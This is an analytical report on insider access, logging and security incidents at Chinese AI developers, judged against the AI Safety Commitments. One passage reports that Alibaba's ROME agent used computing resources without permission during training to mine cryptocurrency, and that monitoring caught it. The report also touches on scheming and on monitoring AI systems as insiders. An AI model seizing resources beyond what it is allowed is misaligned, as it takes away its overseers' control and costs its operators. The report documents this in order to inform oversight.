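Annotators' access is also unclear. According to Stanford CRFM, DeepSeek has published nothing about its annotators' instructions, locations or labour protections. Annotators helped to refine some of the training data for DeepSeek's R1 model, but that data came from an earlier model's answers rather than from users' chats. DeepSeek helped to draft the 2025 standard, which includes rules on authorising annotators, but its account of training does not show whether it follows them.

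### DeepSeek's unreleased weights

DeepSeek says it publishes "all model weights", along with the code for running its models, under a licence that lets anyone download and use them. According to the Future of Life Institute, DeepSeek has also released some checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training. Theft matters less to a company that soon gives its models away, but it still matters before release.

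DeepSeek's account of its training methods contains no rule on who may open or copy an unreleased version of a model. The closest statement is that DeepSeek takes safety measures throughout a model's development, training and deployment, including "internal risk management systems", safety assessments and red-teaming. This statement is as general as Commitment I, so it does not show whether those systems limit employees' access to weights. The institute found no public plan for monitoring how DeepSeek's own staff use its models.

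### What Z.ai says it logs

Z.ai's answers are more specific, although the wording comes from the survey. The Future of Life Institute gave companies a list of safeguards and asked which ones they required when they deployed a frontier model broadly inside the company. Z.ai selected four:

- safeguards against misuse that operate while the model is running
- logging "all inputs and outputs from internal use" and keeping the logs for at least 30 days
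- analysing all internal interactions for abnormal activity, including harmful use
- live monitoring, with automatic editing or replacement of suspicious outputs

If Z.ai does all this, its records should show what an employee asked the model and how the model answered. That goes well beyond both the AI Safety Commitments and the network logs that the Cybersecurity Law requires.

However, Z.ai committed to keeping these records for only 30 days, while the law requires network logs to be kept for at least six months. If a colleague reported an employee's misuse after two months, investigators might see that the employee had connected to the model but not what the model had done for them. Z.ai may keep the records for longer than 30 days.

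The answer also covers only some internal use. The survey defines broad deployment as a stage at which many teams can use a model for normal work, and separates it from "development access" for the teams that build or test a model. A new model may spend weeks at the development level before the rest of the company can use it. Z.ai may also log this use, but it did not commit to doing so in its answer.

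The logs also might not record a theft, because an engineer can copy a file of weights without querying the model, leaving no input or output to log. Z.ai would need separate records of who opened, moved or downloaded the file, and the survey did not list such records as an option.

If many teams already had access to an unreleased model, the logs would be more useful against an executive who used it to pick private investments, because they would contain the executive's questions. But a question about a company's shares looks much like ordinary work, so automated analysis might not flag it. Someone would also have to be willing to investigate the executive, and Z.ai's answers do not cover who reviews the logs or whether senior staff can change or delete them.

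Z.ai described one safety team, its Safety Center, with more than ten technical staff. The team works on immediate product safety, such as preventing users from bypassing a model's safeguards. The description does not include reviewing employees' use of models.

### The safeguard Z.ai did not select

One option on the list would have restricted access to "helpful-only" models, which developers have not trained to refuse harmful requests. Researchers can use these models to study what a model can do without safeguards, but the lack of safeguards also makes them dangerous. Under this option, a company would give only "time-bound access to staff that apply with a legitimate research need".

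Z.ai did not select this option. No other part of the survey comes closer to covering who may access a sensitive unreleased model, so the omission is significant, but it does not prove that every employee can use such a model. The option combines a restriction, an application and a time limit, and a company with only one or two of these might have left the box empty. If Z.ai keeps helpful-only versions within a small team and never deploys them broadly, it could also have thought the option did not apply.

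Z.ai also answered that its risk management for internal deployments is formal but less strict than for public releases. It covers risks including cyber-offence, the use of AI to speed up AI research, and scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. Some of these risks concern the model's behaviour more than the employee's, but an employee who wants to misuse a model could do more harm with one that is good at hacking. That employee may also have access to the model before it goes through the stricter checks for a public release.

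Z.ai appears able to cut off internal use quickly. It said in its survey answers that in the previous 12 months it had tested returning a model to an earlier version and restricting a model's capabilities, including in internal deployments. It also said it had held at least one full emergency drill. These measures could stop an employee from further misusing a model on the company's servers, but they would not affect a copy the employee had already taken.

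All of this rests on Z.ai's word. The institute worked from public material and the companies' answers, and it did not inspect their systems.

The answers also leave out customers' data. Z.ai sells its models as a cloud service and as software that customers run on their own computers. Customers who run a model themselves can decide which of their staff see the chats, but cloud customers must rely on Z.ai to restrict its employees' access. The survey's questions about internal deployment do not cover those restrictions.

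### A broader promise from Anthropic

Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, addresses insiders more directly in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the Future of Life Institute quotes. The company promises to collect logs of "all critical AI-development activities" in one place and to use AI to search them for security threats and for "concerning behavior by insiders (humans as well as AI systems themselves)".

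This covers the development work that Z.ai's answer leaves out, and it identifies insiders as a risk. It could also cover copying weights, if Anthropic counts that as a critical activity. But Anthropic tied the promise to a threshold for models that can automate AI research, and the promise is not evidence that the company has reached this level of monitoring.

Anthropic's policy is weaker on executives, though it acknowledges the problem of an executive with full access. It mentions enforcing rules on model use against employees "up to and including the CEO", and dividing systems so that fewer people can reach each part. According to the institute, these measures appear only as recommendations for the whole industry, so the policy does not commit Anthropic to them.

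### Can employees report abuse?

Colleagues may notice misuse that does not appear in logs, especially if the person responsible is senior enough to avoid scrutiny. The Future of Life Institute found no public whistleblowing policy at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. It also reports that China has no regulatory framework for protecting whistleblowers, which makes a company's own rules more important.

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked Z.ai whether it had a whistleblowing policy covering its frontier AI staff, and Z.ai chose "Prefer not to answer". In 2026 it chose "No changes since last year". Neither answer shows whether Z.ai has such a policy or, if it does, whether the policy is good.

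Alibaba has disclosed a little more. Its Code of Ethics refers to whistleblower rules and procedures for employees, according to the Future of Life Institute. Under the code, employees should report violations of the law, company policies or the code itself to the Compliance Officer, and they are protected from retaliation. The institute links to a copy that Alibaba filed with the US securities regulator in 2014, long before the company released its Qwen models.

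An Alibaba engineer who saw a colleague copying unreleased weights could probably use this channel, because the copying would almost certainly break company policy. The channel would be less useful if the company had approved an executive's private use of a model, since the executive might not have broken any rule. An employee who complained about a senior executive would also be reporting to another officer of the same company.

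Alibaba divides its safety work between the Qwen team and a company-wide security team, which the institute lists among Alibaba's strengths. This division does not show which team decides who may access unreleased weights, or whether either team can refuse a request from senior management.

### How much weight do these documents carry?

A privacy policy is a public statement to users, and a regulator or a court can compare it with what the company did. But DeepSeek's policy is so general that only a serious failure would clearly contradict it. Z.ai's survey answers are easier to prove wrong, because an employee could reveal that the company kept no logs. However, a false answer to a voluntary survey would mainly damage the company's reputation.

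The same statement would be stronger evidence in a listing prospectus. Under Hong Kong law, directors can be liable for investors' losses caused by an untrue statement in a prospectus. This gives a company good reason to check its claims, but also to word them cautiously.

Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all sell cloud services, and a security certificate for such a service can be good evidence that an outside auditor examined how the company manages access to the systems within the certificate's scope. But the certificate covers Qwen, Ernie or Hunyuan weights only if that scope includes the systems where the company trains and stores those models.

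## What did DeepSeek's open database expose?

In January 2025, DeepSeek left a database containing users' chats open to anyone on the internet, without a password. The database also held secret keys and details of the company's internal systems. Wiz, an Israeli cloud security company, found it and published a report on 29 January, five weeks after DeepSeek signed the AI Safety Commitments. DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz alerted the company, but it does not appear to have explained publicly what went wrong.

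### How Wiz found the database

DeepSeek's sudden fame prompted Wiz to check how secure the company's systems looked from the outside. The researchers first mapped the roughly 30 parts of DeepSeek's web domain that anyone could reach. Most looked harmless, including the chatbot, a status page and developer documentation.

The researchers then looked for unusual open ports, the numbered channels through which a computer accepts connections. Two led to a database that required no login. Wiz reports that the search took only minutes. Anyone who connected could type commands to the database in a web browser, and one simple command listed everything it contained.

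One table held more than a million log entries, the earliest from 6 January 2025. That date does not show when the database became open to the internet, because DeepSeek could have collected the entries privately for weeks before exposing them.

### Why logs and keys matter

A log is a running record of what a computer system does. When a user sends a message to a chatbot, the system may record the time, the program that handled the message and any errors. Engineers search these records to find faults. DeepSeek kept its logs in ClickHouse, an open-source database that many companies use to store logs because it searches large amounts of data quickly.

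DeepSeek's logs included chats in plain text, although engineers can trace most faults without seeing what the user wrote. The logs probably duplicated conversations that the company also stored elsewhere. Logs that contain whole conversations need as much protection as the main store of chats, because they can expose the same chats even when the main store is well guarded.

The logs also contained API keys, which work like passwords for computer programs. Someone who copies a key can often act as its owner, for example by using a paid service at the owner's expense or logging in to another system. A copied key keeps working after the database closes, until someone cancels it. Wiz did not report whose keys these were or what they gave access to.

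Other entries revealed the names of internal services and the directory layout of DeepSeek's servers. These details are less sensitive than chats or keys, but they could help an intruder decide what to target next.

### What Wiz saw and what it thought possible

The researchers saw the list of tables and at least some of the entries. The user prompts they viewed were in Chinese, according to Silicon UK's *Sensitive DeepSeek Data Exposed Online*. Wiz did not estimate how many people the leak affected. A million log entries could come from far fewer users, since one message can produce several entries.

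Wiz also concluded that a visitor had full control over database operations, which would normally let someone change or delete records as well as read them. Wiz did not try this. It said it ran no intrusive queries and only listed what was there.

Wiz did not test the most serious dangers in the report. An attacker might have used the database to read other files on the server, including passwords and proprietary information, and might then have gained wider access to DeepSeek's systems. Whether an attacker could have read those files depended on the database's configuration, which Wiz did not check.

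Some press coverage blurred this distinction. CyberScoop's *Wiz researchers find sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to internet* reports that the researchers "pulled sensitive data" from the service, which suggests a larger extraction than Wiz describes. Wiz's own account is better evidence of what its researchers did.

The database was so easy to find that Wiz's co-founder Ami Luttwak thought other people may have found it too, according to *Sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to web, Israeli cyber firm says* (Satter, 2025). His guess is reasonable, but nobody has produced evidence that anyone else copied the data. DeepSeek could have checked its connection records for signs of other visitors, if it kept such records and no intruder had deleted them.

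Wiz's report does not show that the leak exposed model weights. An attacker might have reached them through the keys or server files, but that is speculation. The report also does not show how DeepSeek managed its employees' access. Anyone, including employees, could have read the chats through the open database, but DeepSeek may have had strict rules for its other systems.

Wiz sells cloud security, and its report ends with an invitation to book a product demonstration, so the company had a commercial reason to make the danger sound serious. Outsiders could not check the details because DeepSeek had closed the database before Wiz published. Still, DeepSeek acted on the warning, which suggests the database was open, and Wiz acknowledged what it had not tested. Its direct observations are much more credible than its warnings about what an attacker might have done next.

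### Did DeepSeek break its commitments?

DeepSeek broke the promise in Commitment III that only authorised people could access users' private data. The evidence on the other relevant promises is less conclusive.

| Promise | What the case shows | Did DeepSeek keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised access only (III) | Strangers could read users' chats | No |
| Encrypted storage (III) | The database displayed chats in plain text | Unclear |
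| Monitoring and protection (IV) | Outsiders easily found an open database | Protection failed; monitoring unclear |
| Regular penetration tests (IV) | Nothing about DeepSeek's own tests | Unclear |
| Incident plan (IV) | DeepSeek closed the database quickly | Unclear |
| Improvements after incidents (IV) | DeepSeek later fixed flaws during a Korean inspection | At least partly |

*DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), a study of how governments responded to DeepSeek, reports that Italy's data protection authority wrote to the company's Beijing and Hangzhou entities in January 2025 and treated both as providers of the chatbot. That makes it hard to argue that the Beijing entity, which signed the pledge, had nothing to do with users' chats, even though the Hangzhou entity provides the service under the current privacy policy.

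A better defence, though not a full one, is that DeepSeek had signed only five weeks earlier. The pledge sets no deadlines, and CAICT had given signatories until 15 March to report on their progress. But the Cybersecurity Law had required companies to prevent unauthorised access since 2017, and five weeks was enough time to put a password on a database.

The plain text does not prove that DeepSeek broke its promise of encrypted storage. A database can encrypt its files on disk and still show readable text to anyone with access, and DeepSeek's database was open to everyone.

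DeepSeek's compliance with Commitment IV is harder to judge. Wiz found the exposed database with basic methods, so a competent penetration test would probably have found it too, but DeepSeek might have run its last test before the database went online. Whatever monitoring and testing DeepSeek had did not prevent this leak.

### How DeepSeek responded

Silicon UK reports that Wiz did not know how to contact DeepSeek, so it sent the details to every company email address and LinkedIn profile it could find. Nobody replied, but DeepSeek closed the database within half an hour. Luttwak told Reuters it took less than an hour.

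DeepSeek responded quickly, so someone there must have read the warning, understood it and had the authority to act. But one alert engineer could have closed the database without any plan, so the quick response does not show that the company had the incident plan it had promised. DeepSeek also had no obvious address for researchers to send such warnings to, which a prepared company would have provided.

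Closing the database stopped further access but did not undo any earlier copying. DeepSeek also needed to cancel the exposed keys, work out whether anyone else had connected, and find out why the database was open. It may have done all of this, but it has not said so publicly.

DeepSeek did not answer CyberScoop's questions or immediately reply to Reuters. That week, it publicly blamed a "large-scale malicious attack" for a pause in new registrations, according to Nolan (2025) in *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users’ chat histories*. No evidence connects that attack to the open database.

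An account of the leak would have told users how long their chats were exposed and how many people were affected. DeepSeek may have notified users or the authorities privately, as Chinese law generally required, or it may have decided that it didn't have to tell users because closing the database had prevented any harm. It could justify that decision only if it had good reason to think that nobody besides Wiz had found the data.

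Similar lapses have happened outside China. In 2023 the same security firm found that Microsoft's AI researchers had accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of internal data while sharing open-source training material. The data included passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages, and the faulty link gave visitors full control over the storage. Microsoft disabled the link and published an explanation saying that the leak had not exposed customer data.

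### What South Korea's regulator found

The most useful later evidence on DeepSeek's security comes from South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC). The commission sent DeepSeek questions on 31 January 2025, two days after Wiz published its report, and announced the results of a preliminary inspection on 24 April. Between those dates, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea.

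The commission found security vulnerabilities, which DeepSeek fixed during the inspection. Christakis and Raj report that these included problems with access controls around development environments, the systems engineers use to build and test software. Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) adds that DeepSeek had addressed several vulnerabilities that foreign media had criticised.

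The open database was probably among them. It was the best-known security failure in foreign coverage of DeepSeek, and one of the two web addresses that led to it had a name associated with development work. But neither account of the inspection mentions the database, so the development flaw could have been a separate problem.

These findings are better evidence than a company's own statement because a regulator examined DeepSeek's practices. They show that DeepSeek could improve its security when an authority insisted, but not which employees could enter the development systems or whether those systems held unreleased weights.

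The commission also found that DeepSeek had sent the full text of users' prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine, a ByteDance company and fellow signatory of the AI Safety Commitments. DeepSeek had not told users or obtained their consent. It said the transfers helped with security and the design of its service. The commission replied that these purposes did not require whole prompts, and DeepSeek stopped sending them on 10 April.

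Whether these transfers broke Commitment III depends on who has to authorise access, which the pledge does not specify. If DeepSeek's permission is enough, Volcano Engine's access was authorised. If users have to give permission, DeepSeek broke the commitment again, this time on purpose. The Korean finding makes this omission from the pledge look like a serious weakness.

The inspection also showed that DeepSeek's published policy could differ from its practice. The policy had said that the company collected users' typing patterns and rhythms, but DeepSeek told the commission that it had never done so and had written the clause before it finished designing the service.

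### Did DeepSeek have to improve its security further?

The commission recommended that DeepSeek strengthen the security of its personal data systems. Under Korean law, a company that accepts a corrective recommendation within ten days must treat it like an official order and report on its progress within 60 days, as Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) explains.

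Accounts differ on whether this rule covered the advice on security. Christakis and Raj list stronger security among the measures that became binding. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the corrective recommendation covered overseas transfers and the privacy policy, while less formal advice included better data security. The newspaper's account is more precise, so the commission may not have specifically ordered DeepSeek to do more on security than fix the flaws already found.

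It is also unclear how fully DeepSeek accepted the recommendations. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that the company "partially" accepted them when it resumed downloads on 28 April. Christakis and Raj write that it accepted them, without that qualification.

The commission promised at least two follow-up reviews. Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025. The commission presented its finding that day in a competition for good practice in public administration. This suggests the commission was pleased with how the case went, but a competition entry is weak evidence that DeepSeek's security was sound.

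### Findings in Italy and the United States

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, banned DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data on 30 January 2025, the day after Wiz published its report. It objected partly to DeepSeek storing data in China, which it said violated European rules on security. Christakis and Raj do not link that finding to the open database. The ban was still in force a year later.

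Virginia raised a different security problem when it banned DeepSeek from government devices in February 2025. The governor's order cited research finding that the app turned off encryption on certain Apple devices, which would let someone intercept data on its way to the company. The Chinese text of Commitment III promises encryption only for stored data, so DeepSeek could argue that this flaw did not break the commitment.

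In October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security told federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, and other products built with them, from their systems. China objected to the ban, according to the Associated Press's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026). The order is not in itself evidence of another leak, because a government can ban a product out of distrust for the country it comes from.

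### Chats in Google results, July 2026

DeepSeek users' chats became public again in July 2026, when some appeared in Google's search results. The Russian government newspaper Российская газета reported this in *Переписки с DeepSeek оказались в открытом доступе. Как пользователям обезопасить себя* (2026) and found no confirmation that anyone had hacked DeepSeek or entered private chats. Users had created public links to these chats with the app's "share" button, and Google had indexed the pages.

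*Переписки пользователей с DeepSeek попали в открытый доступ* (2026), from the Russian technology site CNews, puts more of the blame on DeepSeek, attributing the leak to an error in the access-rights settings. The two accounts can both be true if users meant to share a chat with a few people and DeepSeek failed to keep the page out of search engines.

The shared chat links are a weaker case against DeepSeek than the open database, because users chose to create them. DeepSeek could argue that those users authorised anyone with the link to read the chat. But someone who sends a link to a colleague may not expect strangers to find it through Google. If DeepSeek did not make that possibility clear, it is doubtful that those users gave the authorisation that Commitment III requires.

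## What have incidents at other signatories shown?

In incidents at ByteDance, Alibaba and Qihoo 360, security controls sometimes failed and sometimes worked, but the incidents don't show which employees can copy unreleased weights. The ByteDance case is the most informative about insiders. In 2024, before the AI Safety Commitments existed, an intern with legitimate access disrupted a colleague's work on the company's models. Baidu denied a 2025 accusation that an executive had shared access to user data, and nobody has produced evidence to support the accusation.

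| Company | Who had access | How the controls performed | Who made it public | Closest commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 2024 | An intern | Did not prevent the tampering; login records helped to trace it, according to colleagues | Social media users, then the company | IV (the case predates the pledge) |
| Baidu, 2025 | Nobody, as far as the evidence shows | No failure shown | Internet users | III |
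| Alibaba, reported in 2026 | An AI agent in training | Monitoring raised alarms | The researchers themselves | IV, and VI in its 2024 version |
| Qihoo 360, 2026 | Anyone who downloaded the product | Checks before release missed a private key | Outside security researchers | IV |

### The intern at ByteDance

On 19 October 2024 ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project. Chen reports in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* that the intern was on the team that develops the company's advertising technology. ByteDance had informed his university and industry associations but made no public statement until rumours spread on social media two months after the dismissal.

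According to the rumours, the intern had disrupted training on more than 8,000 specialised AI chips, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these figures "seriously exaggerated" (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*). It also denied any effect on its online business, commercial projects or large models.

According to an internal notice of 5 November, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), the intern was unhappy with how the team allocated its resources. In June and July 2024 he wrote and altered code to attack the training runs of a research project. He had been an intern at the company since 2021, so his access is unlikely to have come from a mistake in setting up a newcomer's permissions.

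ByteDance then sued the former intern, Tian Keyu, in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million). Mo and Goh (2024) describe a lawsuit of that size against an intern as unusual. The company also asked for a public apology and 20,000 yuan for expenses, according to TechNode (2024). Company insiders told 凤凰网 that ByteDance had at first left the matter to the university, but went to court because Tian kept denying responsibility and blaming another intern.

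The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract. It rejected the 8 million yuan claim and the demand for an apology, according to 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026.

According to 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), Bloomberg has seen a ruling that orders the payment and strips Tian of all his wages. Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his three years of wages plus some of the company's legal costs, so the wages may be part of that sum rather than an extra penalty.

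The ruling confirms that ByteDance had a valid complaint against Tian, but it doesn't settle how much damage he did. A court can reject a claim for damages because the company failed to prove its losses, even if they were real.

### Ten days or four months?

Tian now admits that he interfered with another intern's programs. In a podcast interview in October 2026, he said he had stopped them by hand about five times in roughly ten days, according to DoNews (2026). He said that the other intern had been shutting down colleagues' programs and that the team's leaders had done nothing about it. He denied carrying out a continuous attack.

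Former colleagues responded with a long document that alleges much worse interference, lasting four months and affecting two projects. One was a research project run by interns that used no more than 100 chips. The other was Goku, a video-generation model to which ByteDance was giving more and more computing power. The company's infrastructure staff also lost time looking for the fault.

The colleagues say they found the cause by chance. On 30 July 2024, while looking into another failed training run, a team member noticed that someone had altered code on one machine. According to the login records, only the machine's owner and Tian had used it. The next day the team found more suspicious code in Tian's own directory. Tian had been attending the meetings where the team tried to work out what was wrong.

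Three people signed the document. 凤凰网 found from their public profiles that all three had been interns at ByteDance and that two were joint first authors of the Goku project. They therefore probably saw some of these events, but that doesn't confirm each allegation. They also have a grievance, since they lost months of work, and Tian has a start-up valued at $200 million to protect. Neither he nor ByteDance had responded to the new allegations when 凤凰网 published them.

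ByteDance's dates, June and July, match neither account. The company wanted the public to believe that the damage was small, but it also had a reason to overstate the damage in court, where it was asking for 8 million yuan.

### What the case shows about insiders

On either account, an intern could stop or damage other people's training runs, which the principle of least privilege is meant to prevent. Researchers who share a cluster often need to use one another's machines, so applying the principle strictly would have slowed the team down. But a team can share machines without letting every member change the code that runs on them.

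TechNode (2024) described the case as evidence of weak security management in ByteDance's training work, and noted that technology companies often give interns critical roles. This is a reasonable explanation of how the interference began. ByteDance did better once it had a suspect. Tian says it quickly cut off his access to its whole system, including its office software, Feishu.

The login records also appear to have worked, but only after somebody knew which machine to check. If the colleagues are right about the four months, the company recorded who used its machines, but nobody reviewed the records for signs of sabotage. Such records help an investigation, but they don't replace an alarm for when someone changes another person's code.

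The same conduct probably would not break the AI Safety Commitments today. Chinese media often call the case "poisoning" (投毒), but Commitment III promises only to detect poisoning of training data, and ByteDance accused Tian of tampering with code. The monitoring promise in Commitment IV may not cover training clusters, and the general promise in Commitment I to manage risk is easy to meet.

Volcano Engine is the only ByteDance company that signed the pledge. Read literally, the pledge would not cover ByteDance's advertising technology team, where Tian worked.

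Nobody has accused Tian of taking model weights out of the company. But someone who can alter a training run may well be able to read the files it produces, so the case also gives some reason to worry about weights being copied.

### How ByteDance punishes leaks

ByteDance's reports on staff misconduct show that leaks are a regular problem there. In November 2024 it announced that it had dismissed 103 people, including contractors and interns. The report described frequent leaks of confidential information and included the intern's case, according to TechNode (2024).

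A December 2025 report covered 120 dismissals at ByteDance. The company publicly identified 28 of the dismissed employees, 14 of whom faced criminal charges, according to Dataconomy (2025). One former employee had repeatedly posted confidential details, including colleagues' ranks and work experience, on Maimai, a professional networking site. Another had spread false rumours about layoffs.

These reports cover all of ByteDance, and the leaks they describe involve gossip about staff more than technology. Neither news account mentions a leak of model weights or singles out the team that builds the company's main models. There is no evidence of such a leak, though one could be among the cases the company did not describe.

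The reports do show that ByteDance investigates leaks and is willing to publicly punish those responsible. This probably deters some employees, but it works less well against someone who expects to earn far more from a stolen model than they would lose by being fired. It also depends on the company noticing the leak.

### Baidu and the executive's daughter

In March 2025 the 13-year-old daughter of a Baidu vice-president got into an argument online and posted other people's personal information, including phone numbers. According to TechNode (2025), internet users identified her from her father's employment certificate, which she had also posted. Many suspected that the personal information came from Baidu and that her father had helped her get it.

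Baidu denied this on 19 March. In a Reuters report carried by GDN Online, it said it bars employees and executives at every level from accessing user data. The company said the teenager's information came from foreign platforms' "doxing databases", which collect stolen personal data so that people can look up and expose others. Baidu also filed a police report about false claims circulating online, including one that the girl had admitted getting database access from her father.

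The next day Baidu's security chief, Chen Yang, repeated the denial at a briefing. The company said it had strict access controls and anonymised its data, SCMP reports. It also set up a fund to combat cybercrime, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The Centre noted that the affair had made users worry about their privacy.

Baidu's explanation is plausible, because a teenager wouldn't need a parent's help if anyone can look up a stranger's phone number in a database of stolen data. Someone could test this explanation by searching those databases for the victims' details. Finding them would support Baidu, though a second source would still be possible. If they weren't there, its explanation would be in serious doubt.

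An outside examination of Baidu's access logs would be a stronger test, because it should reveal whether anyone at the company looked up the victims shortly before the girl posted their details. A police report and a briefing by the company's security chief cannot replace it. But the accusers have not shown that the posts contained anything only Baidu could have known, which is the evidence one would expect if the data had come from its systems.

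The broader claim, that nobody at Baidu can access user data, is harder to accept as stated, because a company that runs cloud storage and a chatbot needs some people who can repair its databases. Baidu may have meant that no one has permission to look up identifiable users, which is more realistic. Anonymisation would support that rule, because an engineer cannot easily find a particular person's phone number in records without names.

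Baidu's wording also confuses forbidding access with preventing it. An employee can be "prohibited" from opening a file that their account can still open. It would help users to know how many accounts can technically reach identifiable data, and whether a vice-president's account is one of them.

If Baidu's claims are true, its rule is stricter than Commitment III, which allows access with authorisation. The company also deserves some credit for expressly applying the rule to executives, whom the commitments do not mention. But Baidu made these claims under pressure and about its own conduct, and the case neither confirms nor refutes them.

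### An AI agent at Alibaba

In a paper that drew wide attention in March 2026, a research team affiliated with Alibaba disclosed that an AI agent called ROME had used computing resources without permission during training, including to mine cryptocurrency. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that this set off internal security alarms. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* reports that the researchers first mistook the alerts for an ordinary security problem, such as an outside intrusion, and traced them to the agent only after they kept recurring.

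Monitoring detected the activity at an Alibaba-affiliated team, but people took longer to work out who or what was responsible. The same alarms might catch an employee who misused the company's computers in a similar way, but not necessarily one who read a file they were allowed to open.

This is one of the few cases in which monitoring clearly covered training, a stage that Commitment IV arguably leaves out. The case also fits the 2024 version of Commitment VI, in which signatories promised to research "uncontrollable elements" in agents. The researchers published what had happened although nothing obliged them to, so other developers can learn from it.

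### A private key in a 360 product

In March 2026, outside researchers found that the installer for Security Claw (安全龙虾), an AI assistant from the security company Qihoo 360, contained a digital certificate and its private key. A certificate lets a browser or an app check that it has reached the genuine website. The private key proves the site's identity, so its owner has to keep it secret. Anyone who downloaded the installer could have copied the key.

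The first public claims relied mainly on screenshots. DomainTools' *Exposure of TLS Private Key for Myclaw 360* (2026) then confirmed mathematically that the key matched the certificate. This is unusually good evidence for such an incident, because anyone with copies of both can repeat the check without trusting the researchers or 360.

The certificate covered every address under the product's domain. According to TechSpot, an attacker with the key could have imitated 360's services, set up convincing login pages or intercepted users' traffic. Nobody has shown that anyone did so.

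According to the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive, 360 argued that the danger was small because the address pointed back to the user's own computer and provided no outside service. The company said that it had asked for the certificate to be revoked and that ordinary users were not affected. It conceded that interception had been theoretically possible while the certificate was valid.

This explanation would account for the mistake, since a program that runs a secure page on the user's own machine needs a key on that machine. It is less convincing about the risk, because the certificate was valid for the whole domain and an attacker could have used the key for addresses other than the one 360 described. The attacker would also have had to steer a victim to a false site, and DomainTools' warning applied only if the certificate remained trusted.

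360 acted on the reports. Public certificate records show that it replaced the certificate with one that uses a new key, according to DomainTools' *Fifteen (Newsletters) On A Skateboard*. TechSpot's article, written before the revocation, noted that the company had not yet issued a statement.

This incident falls under the promise in Commitment IV to identify weaknesses. A routine search of the installer for secret keys would have found this one. The incident concerns how 360 checks the software it ships and has little bearing on which employees can open user data or models. As with DeepSeek's open database, outsiders needed no inside help to find the problem.

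No comparable case seems to have reached the major press from Zhipu, MiniMax, Tencent or Huawei.

### Why the cases give no rate of failure

The public record doesn't show that those four companies have better security than ByteDance or 360. The public learns of an incident when an outsider finds it or the company admits it, and both depend on much more than how often incidents happen. Wiz, for example, examined DeepSeek because the company had suddenly become famous, and ByteDance kept quiet about its intern until rumours forced it to respond.

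Some failures are also much easier to see from outside. Anyone can unpack an installer or look for an open database, but an engineer who copies unreleased weights with a valid account leaves no evidence for outside researchers and may leave little for the company. The known cases therefore probably understate misuse by insiders compared with mistakes exposed on the public internet.

Good monitoring can make a company look worse, because it reveals incidents that would otherwise go unnoticed. If the Alibaba team's alarms had not gone off, the ROME incident might never have been reported. Similarly, the rise in ByteDance's dismissals from 103 to 120 could mean more misconduct, stricter enforcement, or a larger or longer sample.

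In August 2026 Sina carried a report on what it called Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model. The court sentenced an algorithm engineer surnamed Wang to five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer information system, and ordered him to pay his employer about 204,000 yuan. Wang had worked in a department that made short AI dramas. The report does not name the company, so it is unclear whether the case involved a signatory.

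Many incident databases have the same weakness because they are compiled from the news. Counting their entries would measure press coverage, and not very accurately. The OECD's database includes the Alibaba case under the title *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026). The entry's summary was written by software, and its explanation of why the case counts as an incident refers to an unrelated wrongful-death lawsuit over a chatbot.

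Calculating a rate would also require a denominator, such as the number of people with access to each company's models and how long they had it. No signatory has published such figures. Companies must report serious incidents to the Chinese authorities, and totals from those reports would be a better starting point than news stories if the authorities released them. Like news stories, though, the totals would miss any theft the company never noticed.
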